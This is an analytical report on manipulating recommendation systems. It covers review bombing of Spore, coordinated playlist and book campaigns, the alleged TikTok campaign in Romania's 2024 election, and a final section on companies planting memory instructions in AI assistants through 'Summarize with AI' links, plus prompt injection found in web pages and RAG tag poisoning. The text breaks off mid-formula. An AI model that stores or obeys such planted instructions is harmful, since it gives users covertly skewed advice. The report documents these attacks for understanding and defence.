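The same researchers cited *Spore* as a case that looks like an attack but isn't one, because their definition required false identities and these ratings presumably came from many separate people. They also doubted that software could tell when a real person's rating is a political statement or a prank. They suggested that a site relying on its users' opinions might not want to use such software even if it worked.

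The opposing view is that a system should resist any concerted distortion, because 2,000 protesters and one person with 2,000 accounts leave the shopper with the same misleading rating. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Spore War* accepted protest ratings from people who had had trouble with the DRM, but objected to the mass campaign. Most of the raters probably hadn't played the game, and many shoppers look only at the stars. In February 2020, one person imitated a mass campaign by using a batch of new accounts to cut the user score of the game *Kunai* on the review site Metacritic from 8.1 to 1.7 within a day.

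Techdirt's readers argued over whether someone who hasn't bought a product can review it. One defended the *Spore* reviews by saying that nobody should have to buy a crib that had killed children before warning others about it. This is a good defence of the written reviews, because the DRM came with the game, but a weaker defence of the star ratings, which a shopper could easily take as a judgement of how well the game played.

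### Why a song's position matters

The *Spore* protesters had influence roughly in proportion to their numbers, since each rating counted once towards an average. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) looked for ways a group of real users could have more influence than their numbers alone would give them. Hardt and colleagues had introduced the term "algorithmic collective action" the year before, for groups that coordinate the data they supply to a learning system.

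In the 2024 experiment, fans of a little-known artist each add one new song to an existing playlist of their own. The streaming service uses playlists to train a model that recommends the next song. During training, the software repeatedly splits playlists in two, and the model learns which songs tend to follow each beginning. The songs just before the new one therefore affect when the model will recommend it.

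A simplified version shows why some playlist positions are much better than others. Suppose the software recommends the five songs that have most often followed the current one. After a famous hit, the fifth most common follower might appear in 400 playlists, so 100 fans putting the new song there would not get it recommended. After an obscure song, no follower may appear more than once or twice, so two or three fans could be enough. The real model compares whole sequences, but it has a similar cutoff.

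One of the two strategies in the paper therefore places the new song directly after the rarest song in each playlist. Few people listen to any one obscure song, but there are many such songs. Close to half of the tracks in the data appeared in only one playlist.

In the other strategy, fans place the new song just before a song that is common in their own playlists. Playlists that lead up to the same hit tend to have similar beginnings, so this concentrates the fans' efforts on one kind of listener. This strategy needs more people because the new song has to compete with popular ones.

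### The playlist experiment

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner used a million playlists made by American Spotify users between 2010 and 2017, with an average of 66 tracks each. They trained a public version of a transformer model that the streaming service Deezer had used for all its customers on these playlists. They held back 10,000 playlists for testing and gave the model the first one to ten songs of each. The fans controlled between 10 and 20,000 of the other playlists, chosen at random, and their target was a song that appeared in no playlists but theirs.

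The main measure, amplification, compares the song's reach with the fans' effort:

amplification = share of test playlists for which the model recommends the song ÷ share of playlists the fans changed

An amplification of 1 means that the song's reach matches the fans' share of the data. These are the average results for three sizes of group:

| Playlists changed | Amplification, random position | Amplification, after the rarest song | Test playlists reached, after the rarest song |
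|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 (0.02%) | 0.0 | 22.8 | 0.5% |
| About 1,000 (0.1%) | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| About 2,000 (0.2%) | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

Always placing the song in the same position, such as first or sixth, had almost no effect. Amplification peaked at about 25, which was 40 times what an average song got from the same number of appearances. The paper gives the group size for this peak as 60 playlists in one place and 0.025%, or about 250, in another. Placing the song before a hit began to work with about 1,000 playlists. With 20,000, this placement's amplification was about 10, so the model recommended the song for roughly a fifth of the test playlists.

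The fans had to know which songs were rare, and the figures in the table are for fans with perfect information. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also used Spotify's public play counts from 2024, although the playlists were at least seven years older. A group with 1% of the playlists still achieved over 85% of the amplification, and a group with 0.1% achieved about half.

Every recommendation the target song gained displaced another song. Songs at all levels of popularity lost recommendations, but none lost nearly as many as the target gained. Recommendations remained about as accurate as before. Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the target's recommendations replaced a song that suited the playlist.

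Like most of the attacks on stored data, this test involved no listeners. The paper's example of an artist whose streaming income rises from $40 to $1,000 assumes that plays increase as much as recommendations do. The playlists contained no sign that anyone had used such a strategy by 2017.

### Boosting books for other readers

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) studied people who try to improve recommendations for others. Its example was readers on TikTok who deliberately interact with posts about books by marginalised authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses them. In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 said they had interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds.

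Their mathematical model covers recommenders that keep only the strongest patterns in the table of users and items, as matrix factorisation does. A small group's tastes can be too weak a pattern to keep, so its members receive the same popular items as everyone else. Suppose 25 readers each rate a niche book 4, and the software ignores any pattern with a strength below 30. In the simplest case, a pattern's strength is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings:

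√(25 × 4²) = 20

If 100 mainstream readers each add a rating of 3, the strength rises above the threshold:

√(25 × 4² + 100 × 3²) = 36

The software can now recommend the book to the 25 people who want it. The full condition also subtracts a correction for the mainstream readers' other tastes. These readers have to rate the niche book lower than their own favourites, or the software may start recommending it to them too.

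Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on Goodreads data with a small language model that chose two out of four young-adult books for each reader. They picked ten little-recommended authors and added one of these authors' books to the shelves of 80% of the readers of popular books. In the 149 cases where a reader had wanted the target book, the model picked it 47 times without these additions and 145 times with them. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the wrong options were random books and would rarely have included a target, so the test provides little evidence about readers who might receive these books without wanting them. A real campaign would also struggle to recruit 80% of mainstream readers.

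Fedorova and colleagues argue that platforms can benefit too, partly because the campaign increases engagement. That result follows almost directly from the model, which counts the extra ratings as engagement whether or not anyone enjoyed the books. The results would also be the same if the 100 helpers were bots, and they leave the effect of bots to future work.

Other papers, including *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) and *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), study what happens when several groups act at once. Under the theory in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), groups with the same aim count as one larger group, while groups of similar size with conflicting aims destroy each other's guarantees of success. The theory covers software that sorts things into categories, not recommenders,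 but rival fan clubs would probably hinder each other too, since they would be competing for the same few places.

### What a detector could tell apart

A shilling attacker has to create each account and invent a history for it, whereas a fan already has both and changes only one song in a playlist of about 66. The detectors described earlier, which examine one profile at a time, would therefore have very little to detect.

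Comparing playlists would reveal more, as similar comparisons did with groups of fake clickers on Taobao. If hundreds of people add the same new song directly after an obscure one, the pattern is unlikely to be chance. An ordinary hit also enters many playlists at once, but presumably in more varied positions. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner didn't test such a detector. Even a good one would show only that people had coordinated, not whether they were sincere fans.

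Amazon seems to have had this problem in 2008. On 12 September, about 2,200 *Spore* reviews disappeared and returned the same day, according to Consumerist's *Amazon Pulls Negative Reviews Of 'Spore,' Then Reinstates Them* (2008). Amazon called it a technical glitch. The next month, more than 100 reviews disappeared from the page for *Crysis Warhead*, another EA game with the same copy protection. In The Register's *Is Amazon censoring anti-DRM reviews?* (2008), Amazon's spokeswoman said that the two incidents were similar, and that safeguards sometimes removed content that "seems questionable". If that was the cause, the safeguards had flagged sincere reviews as suspicious.

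A company can also check each account's age, purchases and login locations. These records would help distinguish the *Spore* crowd from the one person who attacked *Kunai*. They are less useful for detecting paid reviewers, who may have old accounts and real purchases, or for classifying volunteers who coordinate for a political candidate.

### Whether to treat it as manipulation

One argument for leaving real users alone is that the recommendations they change were never neutral. In the playlist experiment, 10% of artists received 80% of the recommendations before any fans intervened. A fan who adds a song she likes is also giving the service the true information it requests about her taste.

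But that justifies adding the song, not choosing its position. A fan who places it after the rarest track chooses that position for its effect on the model, and has many times the influence of a fan who places it anywhere else. The mainstream readers in Fedorova and colleagues' study go further, because they use their real accounts to report interest in books that don't interest them. That information is false, even if the purpose is generous. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also warn that popular artists could use strategic song placement to increase their lead, and that one person who controls many playlists could use it too.

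A platform can close accounts with false identities and, without banning real users, limit how much their coordinated behaviour counts. The game shop Steam has done something like this since 2019. Its owner, Valve, leaves protest reviews visible but excludes them from a game's score if it considers their subject irrelevant to whether future buyers will be happy with the game, as GamesIndustry.biz's *Steam removes "off-topic review bombs" from overall game review scores* explains. Shoppers can change a setting to include them.

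Valve's policy covers protests about DRM, so it could have removed most of the *Spore* ratings from the score. That would have helped shoppers who only wanted to know whether the game was fun. But it would also have hidden a real drawback from anyone who reads only the score, since a buyer who replaces a computer every few years might well be unhappy with a limit of three activations. Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores* quotes Valve as saying that it leaves out all reviews posted during a protest, which also excludes those from customers who reviewed the game itself.

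## TikTok and the Romanian presidential election of 2024

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent sceptical of NATO and the European Union, entered Romania's presidential election in October 2024 and declared no campaign spending. Four weeks before the first round, he was polling below 1%. On 24 November he came first with nearly 23%, or more than two million votes. On 6 December, two days before the run-off against Elena Lasconi, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

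Romanian intelligence services had described a coordinated campaign for Georgescu on TikTok and suggested that a foreign state was behind it. Georgescu said he owed his popularity to volunteers. As with the *Spore* ratings, whether this was an attack depends largely on whether sincere supporters controlled the accounts, and the published evidence doesn't show whether they did.

### Comments, hashtags and a borrowed advertising campaign

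VIGINUM, the French government's service for detecting foreign interference online, described the alleged method in a report in February 2025. *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), the Romanian version of the report, describes a large group of accounts and a set of paid influencers whose effects reinforced each other.

According to Romanian intelligence documents cited in the report, nearly 25,000 pro-Georgescu accounts became highly active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 dated from 2016. (TikTok didn't operate outside China then, so they presumably began on Musical.ly, whose accounts TikTok took over in 2018.) The accounts had been barely active until 11 November. Through Telegram and Discord channels, some set up as early as September 2022, supporters received videos and instructions on which hashtags to use and where to comment. Many of the comments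 praised Georgescu under popular posts, including those of rival candidates.

VIGINUM argues that TikTok's recommender treated all this activity as an emerging trend and so showed videos about Georgescu to more people, including those who mainly watched other subjects. This is plausible but is the least documented step. In a feed that ranks by engagement, a comment under a rival's video counts first as engagement with that video. The comment could help Georgescu if the recommender came to associate his name with popular topics, if his name appeared among TikTok's suggested searches, or if readers looked him up themselves. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a study of researchers' access to platform data, mentions the search suggestions but calls the evidence preliminary.

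The campaign recruited the influencers through FameUp, a Romanian website where advertisers hire them. More than 100 took part, with over eight million followers between them. Following a script, they urged people to vote and described an ideal president without naming anyone. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments with claims that Georgescu fitted the description. Romania's Interior Ministry reported that the campaign's videos and hashtags reached ninth place in TikTok's worldwide trends.

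That is one of the few reports of a ranking in this case, but influencers with a real audience of millions might have reached ninth place without fake comments. The influencers were also cheap. At the rate the ministry quoted, about €78 per 20,000 followers, an audience of eight million would have cost around €31,000. By comparison, Botan's *Algorithmic Influence on Elections* reports that Romania's main parties spent about €4.94 million on Meta's platforms in the month before the elections.

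Georgescu's supporters may not have paid for the influencers. *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook* (Šlerka, 2025) reports that Romania's tax authority and journalists traced the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party (PNL), whose candidate was Nicolae Ciucă. Kensington Communication, the agency that commissioned the campaign, says someone changed the hashtags on FameUp without the agency's knowledge, for example from "balance and seriousness" to "balance and verticality". FameUp denies working with Georgescu's campaign. *Stenograme* (Buciu, 2026), a newer report on the criminal case, also describes a campaign for Ciucă that someone diverted to support Georgescu. If so, Georgescu's supporters attached their candidate to a rival's advertising, much as sellers on Taobao attached poor products to popular ones.

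The best-documented payments came from Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian businessman. Viewers of a TikTok live broadcast can buy virtual gifts for its creator, who exchanges them for cash. According to VIGINUM, Peșchir gave pro-Georgescu influencers at least $381,000 in gifts in the month before the vote. Prosecutors later counted about $880,000 between March 2024 and January 2025. They accuse him of bribing voters and in October 2026 sent him to trial on 874 counts, according to Pușcaș (2026), in *Finanțatorul lui Călin Georgescu pe TikTok, trimis în judecată*. In case transcripts reported in Mediafax's *„Le-am dat șah-mat la TikTok. Punem președinte nou* (2026), Peșchir said he had the money and methods to lift promotional broadcasts to the top of TikTok's rankings.

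No court has yet reached a verdict on the charges. If prosecutors prove them, the payments would show an attempt to influence voters and perhaps rankings, but they would not establish whether the gifts affected who saw Georgescu.

### Two networks of similar size

VIGINUM says it based its description of the TikTok campaign mainly on other people's work, including the declassified intelligence notes, press investigations and TikTok's reports. VIGINUM's original research concerned the companies that had approached influencers. Its report therefore doesn't independently confirm that the 25,000 accounts existed or worked together.

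The intelligence services said that each account connected from its own internet address, which made it impossible to link the accounts to one network by address. Evidence of coordination must come from something else, such as the timing of their posts, but organised volunteers could produce the same pattern. According to one of the declassified notes, TikTok attributed the activity to "coordinated volunteers" and compared it to a guerrilla campaign.

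TikTok has also disputed the figure of 25,000. According to bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*, it told both the Romanian authorities and the Commission that it had found no sign of a coordinated group that large, either in its own searches or in what others had shown it. The statement appears in the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II*, a February 2026 staff report which argues that European regulation censors Americans. The staff's argument and TikTok's interest in protecting its reputation are reasons for caution, but anyone who relies on the figure still has to address the denial.

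TikTok did find fake accounts. These are the networks promoting Romanian candidates or parties that TikTok (2024) described in a series of updates that ran into January 2025, with the final follower count for the largest taken from Šlerka:

| Accounts | Followers | Whom they promoted | Where they operated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 1,781 | Georgescu | Romania |
| 12 | 1,704 | Mircea Geoană, an independent | Romania |
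| 21 | 123 | Ciucă and the PNL | Romania |
| 68 | 2 | The Social Democratic Party | Moldova |
| 27,217 | 70,800 | Mainly the AUR party, and to a smaller extent Georgescu | Turkey |

By early December, the group of 78 accounts was the only one focused on Georgescu that TikTok had found. It was tiny, and TikTok broke it up only after the first round. Botan considered it small compared with the coordinated activity other observers had reported.

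The largest network mainly promoted the Alliance for the Union of Romanians (AUR), a far-right party whose presidential candidate, George Simion, was among the favourites but failed to reach the run-off. TikTok removed 4,453 of the network's accounts and then another 22,764, a total of 27,217 (VIGINUM gives 27,199). TikTok concluded that someone had paid a seller of fake engagement to post comments, but it couldn't identify the customer. The accounts averaged fewer than three followers each, so they would have reached almost nobody through their own pages, and any influence had to come from their comments on other people's videos.

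According to Šlerka, Romanian prosecutors describe two separate networks. One had more than 20,000 accounts, created in 2022 and 2023 and controlled from Turkey, which posted over 2.1 million comments supporting Georgescu. The other was the group of about 25,000 accounts in the intelligence documents, which became active two weeks before the vote. The network TikTok removed resembles the first in its size, location and reliance on comments, though TikTok and the prosecutors disagree about whom it mainly promoted. Its total is also close to that of the second, but none of the removals in the table otherwise resembles that group.

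TikTok also reported preventing or removing about 64 million fake likes in Romania between September and the end of December. That total covers videos on every subject and includes likes that were blocked before they could have any effect. Some fake likes do get through. Šlerka and colleagues at the Czech news site Investigace.cz paid less than three euros for 1,000 likes on a cat video, and the likes arrived within minutes. The team did not report whether TikTok then recommended the video to more people.

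### How much did the feed change?

Nobody outside TikTok appears to have measured how much more often it recommended videos about Georgescu because of the coordinated accounts.

Outsiders have mostly counted followers and views instead. Botan found that in the week of 10 to 16 November, Georgescu's followers and video views both more than tripled. Such counts show rapid growth, but they disagree about its size. Botan puts the total views of his posts by the first round at 62.7 million. Another organisation, Alliance4Europe, counted 98 million between September and 18 November and a further 52 million over the following week. Botan's observatory had repeatedly applied for direct access to platform data without success, so it used commercial tools that collect public figures. (A later section covers researchers' legal access to such data.)

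If 25,000 suspect accounts had each watched 20 of Georgescu's videos a day, they would have produced 3.5 million views in a week, or 7% of the 52 million. To produce all 52 million, each account would have had to watch about 300 a day. These figures are rough, but they suggest that most of the audience was probably other people, unless someone was also buying views in bulk. They don't show whether TikTok recommended the videos to those people because of fake engagement or because earlier viewers had actually liked them.

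Growth also has causes other than manipulation. By the end of November, the main hashtags associated with Georgescu had 1.4 billion views. They gained another 1.7 billion between 6 December and 27 January, while TikTok was removing the largest fake network. By then the annulment had made him famous, and a hashtag's total can include videos by journalists and opponents. The widely quoted rise in his followers during November, from about 20,000 to more than 540,000, has the same problem, because that period includes six days after his surprise victory in the first round. Šlerka takes the follower figures from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.

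BROD (2025), the Bulgarian-Romanian media observatory where Botan works, pointed to a video that gained four million views overnight on a new Georgescu account after the European Commission had begun its investigation. BROD interpreted this as fake traffic attracting real traffic. But Georgescu was the best-known politician in the country, so the video might have gained as many views without fake traffic.

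Other evidence makes it more credible that the feed was affected. According to the declassified notes, TikTok, which has internal data that outsiders lack, said the follower growth of accounts promoting Georgescu did not fit the usual organic pattern. However, this statement is about followers rather than recommendations, and it reached the public through the intelligence services.

The campaign group Global Witness commissioned the polling company Survation to survey Romanians aged 18 to 35 about their TikTok use. Of those surveyed, 73% said they had seen content about Georgescu often or very often before the election, and people saw it whether or not they followed him. His videos had evidently spread well beyond his followers, but TikTok is designed to show people videos from accounts they don't follow. The survey can't show what they would have seen without the campaign, and it doesn't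 represent older voters.

The Romanian news outlet Recorder ran the closest thing to an experiment. According to VIGINUM, Recorder used a few thousand fake accounts to give a TikTok account a million views and thousands of comments, and TikTok soon began suggesting that account to real users. This supports the alleged mechanism, but VIGINUM mentions no comparison with a similar account that received no fake engagement, so it is unclear how much of the result the fake engagement caused.

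Researchers can examine a live feed by creating test accounts with known viewing histories and recording what TikTok shows them. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) examined the platform's recommendations during the American campaign. Nobody can now run such a test on the Romanian feed of November 2024, and tests on today's feed would be a poor substitute. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that such audits are hard to reproduce and that their findings soon go out of date. Even a test run at the right time would have shown how much Georgescu content people saw, but not whether manipulation or real popularity put it there.

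TikTok's own filtering may also explain some of Georgescu's growth. VIGINUM reports an accusation that TikTok failed to recognise his videos as election material, so they escaped the filtering it applied to other candidates' posts. A TikTok spokesperson told the news site Context that the claim that his account was treated differently was "categorically false". TikTok says it classified every candidate's account as political. If the accusation is true, comparing Georgescu's growth with his rivals' would overstate the effect of the fake accounts, because the difference would include the advantage he gained from TikTok's mistake.

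### From the feed to the vote

VIGINUM states that over-exposure online is not enough to explain why people vote for a candidate. The polls are little help in explaining Georgescu's result. One in mid-November gave him 6.2%, and another on 20 and 21 November gave him 10.6%. Hundreds of thousands of people may have chosen him in the last few days, or the polls may have missed many of his supporters, or both.

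Šlerka thinks Georgescu succeeded mainly by uniting dissatisfied young people at home with Romanians who had moved abroad. In a 2024 survey, up to 90% of Romanians aged 18 to 35 considered politicians dishonest. This discontent helps explain why an outsider did well, but it had existed for some time and doesn't explain why support for Georgescu in particular rose so quickly. Exposure on TikTok could plausibly explain that rise. How much of the exposure depended on fake accounts is much less clear, because Georgescu's own videos and his real volunteers were reaching people on TikTok at the same time.

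The Constitutional Court annulled the election because irregularities had distorted the fairness of the vote and equal opportunity between candidates, and because the campaign had broken the rules on transparent financing. These grounds don't require evidence that TikTok's recommendations changed, or that enough votes changed to alter the result, and the court did not try to establish either. Georgescu declared that he had spent nothing, yet influencers were paid, which supports the complaint about financing even if the fake comments had no effect.

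Critics can fairly object that cancelling millions of votes is an extreme remedy for a breach whose effect nobody measured. But a court that waited for proof of the effect could probably never act, given how little anyone can establish about TikTok's feed. Georgescu's appeals did not resolve this disagreement. Romanian courts rejected them, and in March 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held that the article he relied on protects elections to legislatures, not to a presidency, which doesn't endorse the evidence about TikTok. Romania's election commission then barred Georgescu from the May rerun, which Nicușor Dan won.

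The annulment was still disputed in late November 2026, when AUR presented a report of more than 400 pages criticising it. In the report, the party accuses the court, the secret services and the European Commission (Rachieru, 2026, *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*). The Romanian presidency replied the next day that the document "brings no new arguments to the legal debate". AUR has a political interest in the matter, and the largest fake network TikTok found was promoting the party. But TikTok did not find out who had ordered the network, so its existence is not evidence against AUR.

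### The attribution to Russia

According to *Raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor* (Cristescu, 2026), AUR also argues in its report that the accusation of Russian interference served as a "common language" for several groups with an interest in the annulment. The public evidence for Russian direction is weak, whether or not that theory is right.

The case for Russian involvement relies partly on similarities to activity elsewhere. Romania's foreign intelligence service said that similar methods had been used in connection with Russia's war in Ukraine and in Moldova's 2024 elections. Cyberattacks on Romanian election systems accompanied the online campaign. The operators of the network run from Turkey registered its accounts with addresses from rambler.ru, a Russian email service. The methods and email addresses don't establish Russian involvement, because anyone can copy a method or open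 a Russian email account.

Other leads do not point directly to Russia. Romanian intelligence said that FA Agency, supposedly a South African firm, had offered influencers €1,000 to share a video supporting Georgescu. *Le Monde* found that the agency was a front for the Polish branch of a gambling-marketing company. VIGINUM also found technical links between that company and Zlodei, a Ukrainian advertising firm whose head has publicly supported Ukraine against Russia. A Russian client could have hired such firms through intermediaries, but VIGINUM concluded that the campaign's sponsor remained unknown. In May 2025, Šlerka wrote that nobody had yet been able to prove the Russian role.

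Some press reports have claimed more than the evidence supports. *France's cyber agency warns TikTok manipulation could again hit Romania's vote*, an article on the news site Universul.net, said that VIGINUM had uncovered a large-scale "Russian influence operation", but the agency's report had not reached that conclusion. The claim became stronger as publications repeated it, as did the claim about attacks on Amazon, Sony and eBay.

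### The European Commission's investigation

On 17 December 2024, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to the Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), the proceedings cover TikTok's recommender systems and its policies on political advertisements and paid political content. The Commission was particularly concerned with the risk that someone might manipulate the recommender systems through coordinated fake activity or automation.

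The Commission has to decide whether TikTok managed these risks properly, and whether an attack succeeded does not settle that question. A decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but it would not necessarily show that the fake accounts changed anyone's feed.

The law sets no deadline for the Commission's investigation of TikTok. In January 2026 the Commission was still "collecting facts and data", according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). That month, two Romanian members of the European Parliament called its progress unacceptably slow. On 8 October 2026 a Commission spokesman said the investigation was continuing and also drew on evidence from other countries' elections (Hodea, *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*, 2026). The Commission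 expected to reach its conclusions by the end of the year, according to Draghici's *Documente secrete despre alegerile anulate din România, trimise la Bruxelles* (2026). It does not appear to have announced any by early December.

The Commission has meanwhile reached two preliminary findings against TikTok, neither of which is about fake accounts or the Romanian election. In February 2026 it objected to addictive design, according to AiSeek's *EU Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of DSA over feed risks* (2026). On 6 November it objected to the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender, in which the feed keeps showing people more of what they have already watched. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* gives sadness, isolation and body image as examples of harmful content.

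The election investigation could still provide the missing estimate of how far Georgescu's videos would have spread without the fake engagement. On 5 December 2024, the day before the annulment, the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data on risks to elections held in the EU from 24 November onwards. It can also demand internal documents and access to the algorithms. Investigators could make the estimate if the surviving records show which accounts engaged with each video and how widely TikTok then recommended it.

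## Companies planting recommendations in AI assistants

People can now ask an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, what to buy or read instead of looking through a shop's listings or a feed. The assistant then acts as a recommender system, often naming only one or two items. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were trying to influence these recommendations by planting notes about themselves in assistants' memories. There is good evidence of the attempts, but nobody appears to have measured how often they worked on real users.

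### How a stored note affects later advice

An assistant may name a product because its language model learned the name in training, because a web page it has just looked up praises the product, or because of stored information about the user. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) isolated the effect of the name by giving three language models lists of ten skincare products that were identical except for their brand names. One brand was real and nine were invented. The models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. In head-to-head tests, though, an invented brand won about half the time once its rating was 0.075 stars higher. The familiar name wins mainly when the model has no other information to separate the products, so a seller can gain a lot by supplying some.

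One way to plant a recommendation is to put a note in the assistant's memory. Willison (2024), a software developer who examined ChatGPT's memory feature when it first appeared, found that the model had a tool for saving notes. Saved notes were added to the text the model received at the start of later conversations, while the model itself stayed the same.

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, shows how much stored information can affect product advice. In one example, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist, but with memory it recommends a particular trigger to connect the camera and flash units the user owns. A stored note that a certain shop was the best authority on camera equipment could also influence the answer, whether or not the user had meant to save it.

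### What Microsoft found

Microsoft's security researchers spent 60 days reviewing AI-related links in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, intended to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services.

Most major assistants allow a web link to open a conversation with a prompt already filled in. The companies put such links behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". A reader who clicked one to get a summary of the page also sent the assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or as the place to go for a whole subject. The most aggressive prompts included full advertising copy, with product features and selling points.

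According to Microsoft, every case involved a real business rather than hackers or scammers, and one of the businesses sold security products. The businesses didn't need much skill, because free software and website plugins add the buttons automatically. The sellers of these tools call them a "growth hack" for getting a website into AI memory. The Viking employee who wrote over a thousand Amazon guides in 2002 was also using an ordinary feature for marketing, but anyone who opened a guide could read it. The button's label mentions only the summary, so readers learn about the other instruction only if they inspect the link or read the prompt when it opens.

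Reflectiz's *AI Recommendation Poisoning*, from August 2026, describes two more examples on live websites. A company selling consent-management software had added buttons with prompts instructing assistants to tag its site as a source of expertise. A web security company had put "ask AI" buttons on the pages where it compared itself with competitors. Their prompt instructed the assistant to base its summary only on the company's own page and to save the company's site as a trusted source. Reflectiz sells a service that detects such links, and it gives no count of them or measurement of their effect.

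### What the count does and doesn't measure

The figure of 50 counts different prompts, not clicks or affected users. It is probably a minimum, since people also find these buttons on websites without receiving a link by email. Microsoft used a fictional website to show that an assistant could store such an instruction, but it did not report how often this happened to real users, how often the advice they later received changed, or what they did as a result. Its examples of harm are imagined, including one in which a finance chief commits millions to the wrong cloud supplier.

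An invented example shows how much depends on the missing figures. Suppose 10,000 people click a company's button. The assistant stores the instruction for 30% of them, 10% of those people later ask about the company's type of product, and the note changes the answer for 20% of those who ask:

10,000 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 60 people with different advice

The result ranges from zero, if the assistant ignores the instruction, to 1,000, if it always stores and follows it. Many of the prompts asked the assistant only to cite or trust the company, so it could obey by citing the company's blog more often without recommending its products.

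Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. It has added protections to Copilot, and in several cases could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported. A count of prompts found over 60 days therefore can't show how many would still work.

The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, gives the count as "over 50 companies", apparently confusing the number of prompts with the number of companies. It also treats the harm as having happened, on the grounds that Microsoft had tracked real attempts.

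### One person's memory instead of a crowd

A company that plants a note in an assistant's memory doesn't need the fake accounts, filler items or surrogate model that a shilling attacker needs, because the note only has to influence one person's assistant. But the note affects nobody else, so the company has to get 1,000 people to click in order to reach 1,000 people. A successful shilling attack can change recommendations for users who have never visited the attacker's page.

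The closest precedent is the 2013 experiment that polluted people's YouTube histories through their own accounts. That attack could only suggest that a user was interested in something, whereas a company can write the conclusion it wants into a planted note. The company also doesn't need a security flaw like the one the 2013 researchers used, because the user clicks the button and the assistant receives the prompt as the user's own request.

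Microsoft lists several protections against planted recommendations, including filters for known patterns and software that separates the user's instructions from outside content. Reflectiz points out that a prompt delivered by a link gets past defences that look for instructions in retrieved web pages. A filter could look for requests to remember a trusted source, but it may also catch requests from users who want to save one. Microsoft also lets users view and delete Copilot's memories, but this helps only if they think to check.

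Other people's honest behaviour can dilute fake ratings but not a note planted in an assistant's memory. The note may last until the user deletes it or the assistant's developer changes how memory works. ChatGPT's original memory relied heavily on explicit requests to remember something. In April 2025, it added a background process that gathers information from past conversations, and the June 2026 system relies on a more capable version. Users can review and correct a summary of what it has gathered.

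This change could weaken planted instructions. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user complains that ChatGPT now seems to remember only a general summary of instructions they had deliberately saved. A planted request to trust a website might be lost in the same way. But the prompt also becomes part of the user's chat history, so the background process might pick it up even without the word "remember". OpenAI presented the change as a way to keep memories accurate and up to date, not as a defence against planted prompts, and its effect on such prompts is unknown.

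### Later tests

*MemoryDojo* (2026), published in November, tests how a planted instruction spreads through an assistant's memory. Its simulated agents work through many sessions and create large numbers of other memories before and after the attack. A single poisoned item could influence behaviour in later sessions, but memory systems differed substantially in whether they retrieved the item, spread it to other memories or acted on it. These results support Microsoft's account of the mechanism and of the variation between assistants, but they don't measure how often a shopper who clicks a summary button later gets different advice.

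An AI system can also pick up planted instructions when it reads a web page, without anyone clicking a special link. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, along with two other sources, and confirmed 15,387 planted instructions. Of these, 1,521 were meant to manipulate reputations, for example by promoting a product or demanding a positive review. They came from only 139 hosts (roughly, websites). One host supplied over a third of the 1,521, with 541 nearly identical instructions to treat its pages as the authoritative source on a topic. The number of instructions therefore greatly overstates the number of people planting them.

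The researchers then asked 13 language models to summarise pages containing 100 of the planted instructions. Closed commercial models followed the instruction in 5 of 800 trials, or 0.6%. Small open models followed it in 8% of trials when software had reduced the page to plain text, which removes the signs that an instruction was hidden from human readers.

These rates don't apply to the "Summarize with AI" links. The 100 instructions served many purposes, such as making a model produce random numbers, and the test didn't involve memory or product advice. A model should also treat instructions in a web page with caution, but it has much more reason to follow a prompt that appears to come from its user.

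### Rewriting what the assistant retrieves

A seller can also try to influence an assistant by changing a product's description, without giving the assistant any instructions. Many recommenders built on language models use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software first retrieves items whose text seems to match the user's tastes, and a language model then ranks them. The software finds matches by converting each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

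Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025), in *Poison-RAG*, tested attacks on such a system using MovieLens data on 365 users and 3,079 films. They changed only the films' tags, which are short keywords such as "zombie" or "survival". The aim was to get rarely chosen films recommended more and popular films recommended less. They scored each possible tag t for a film i like this:

score = log( P(t | opposite group) ÷ P(t | film's own group) ) × s(t, i)

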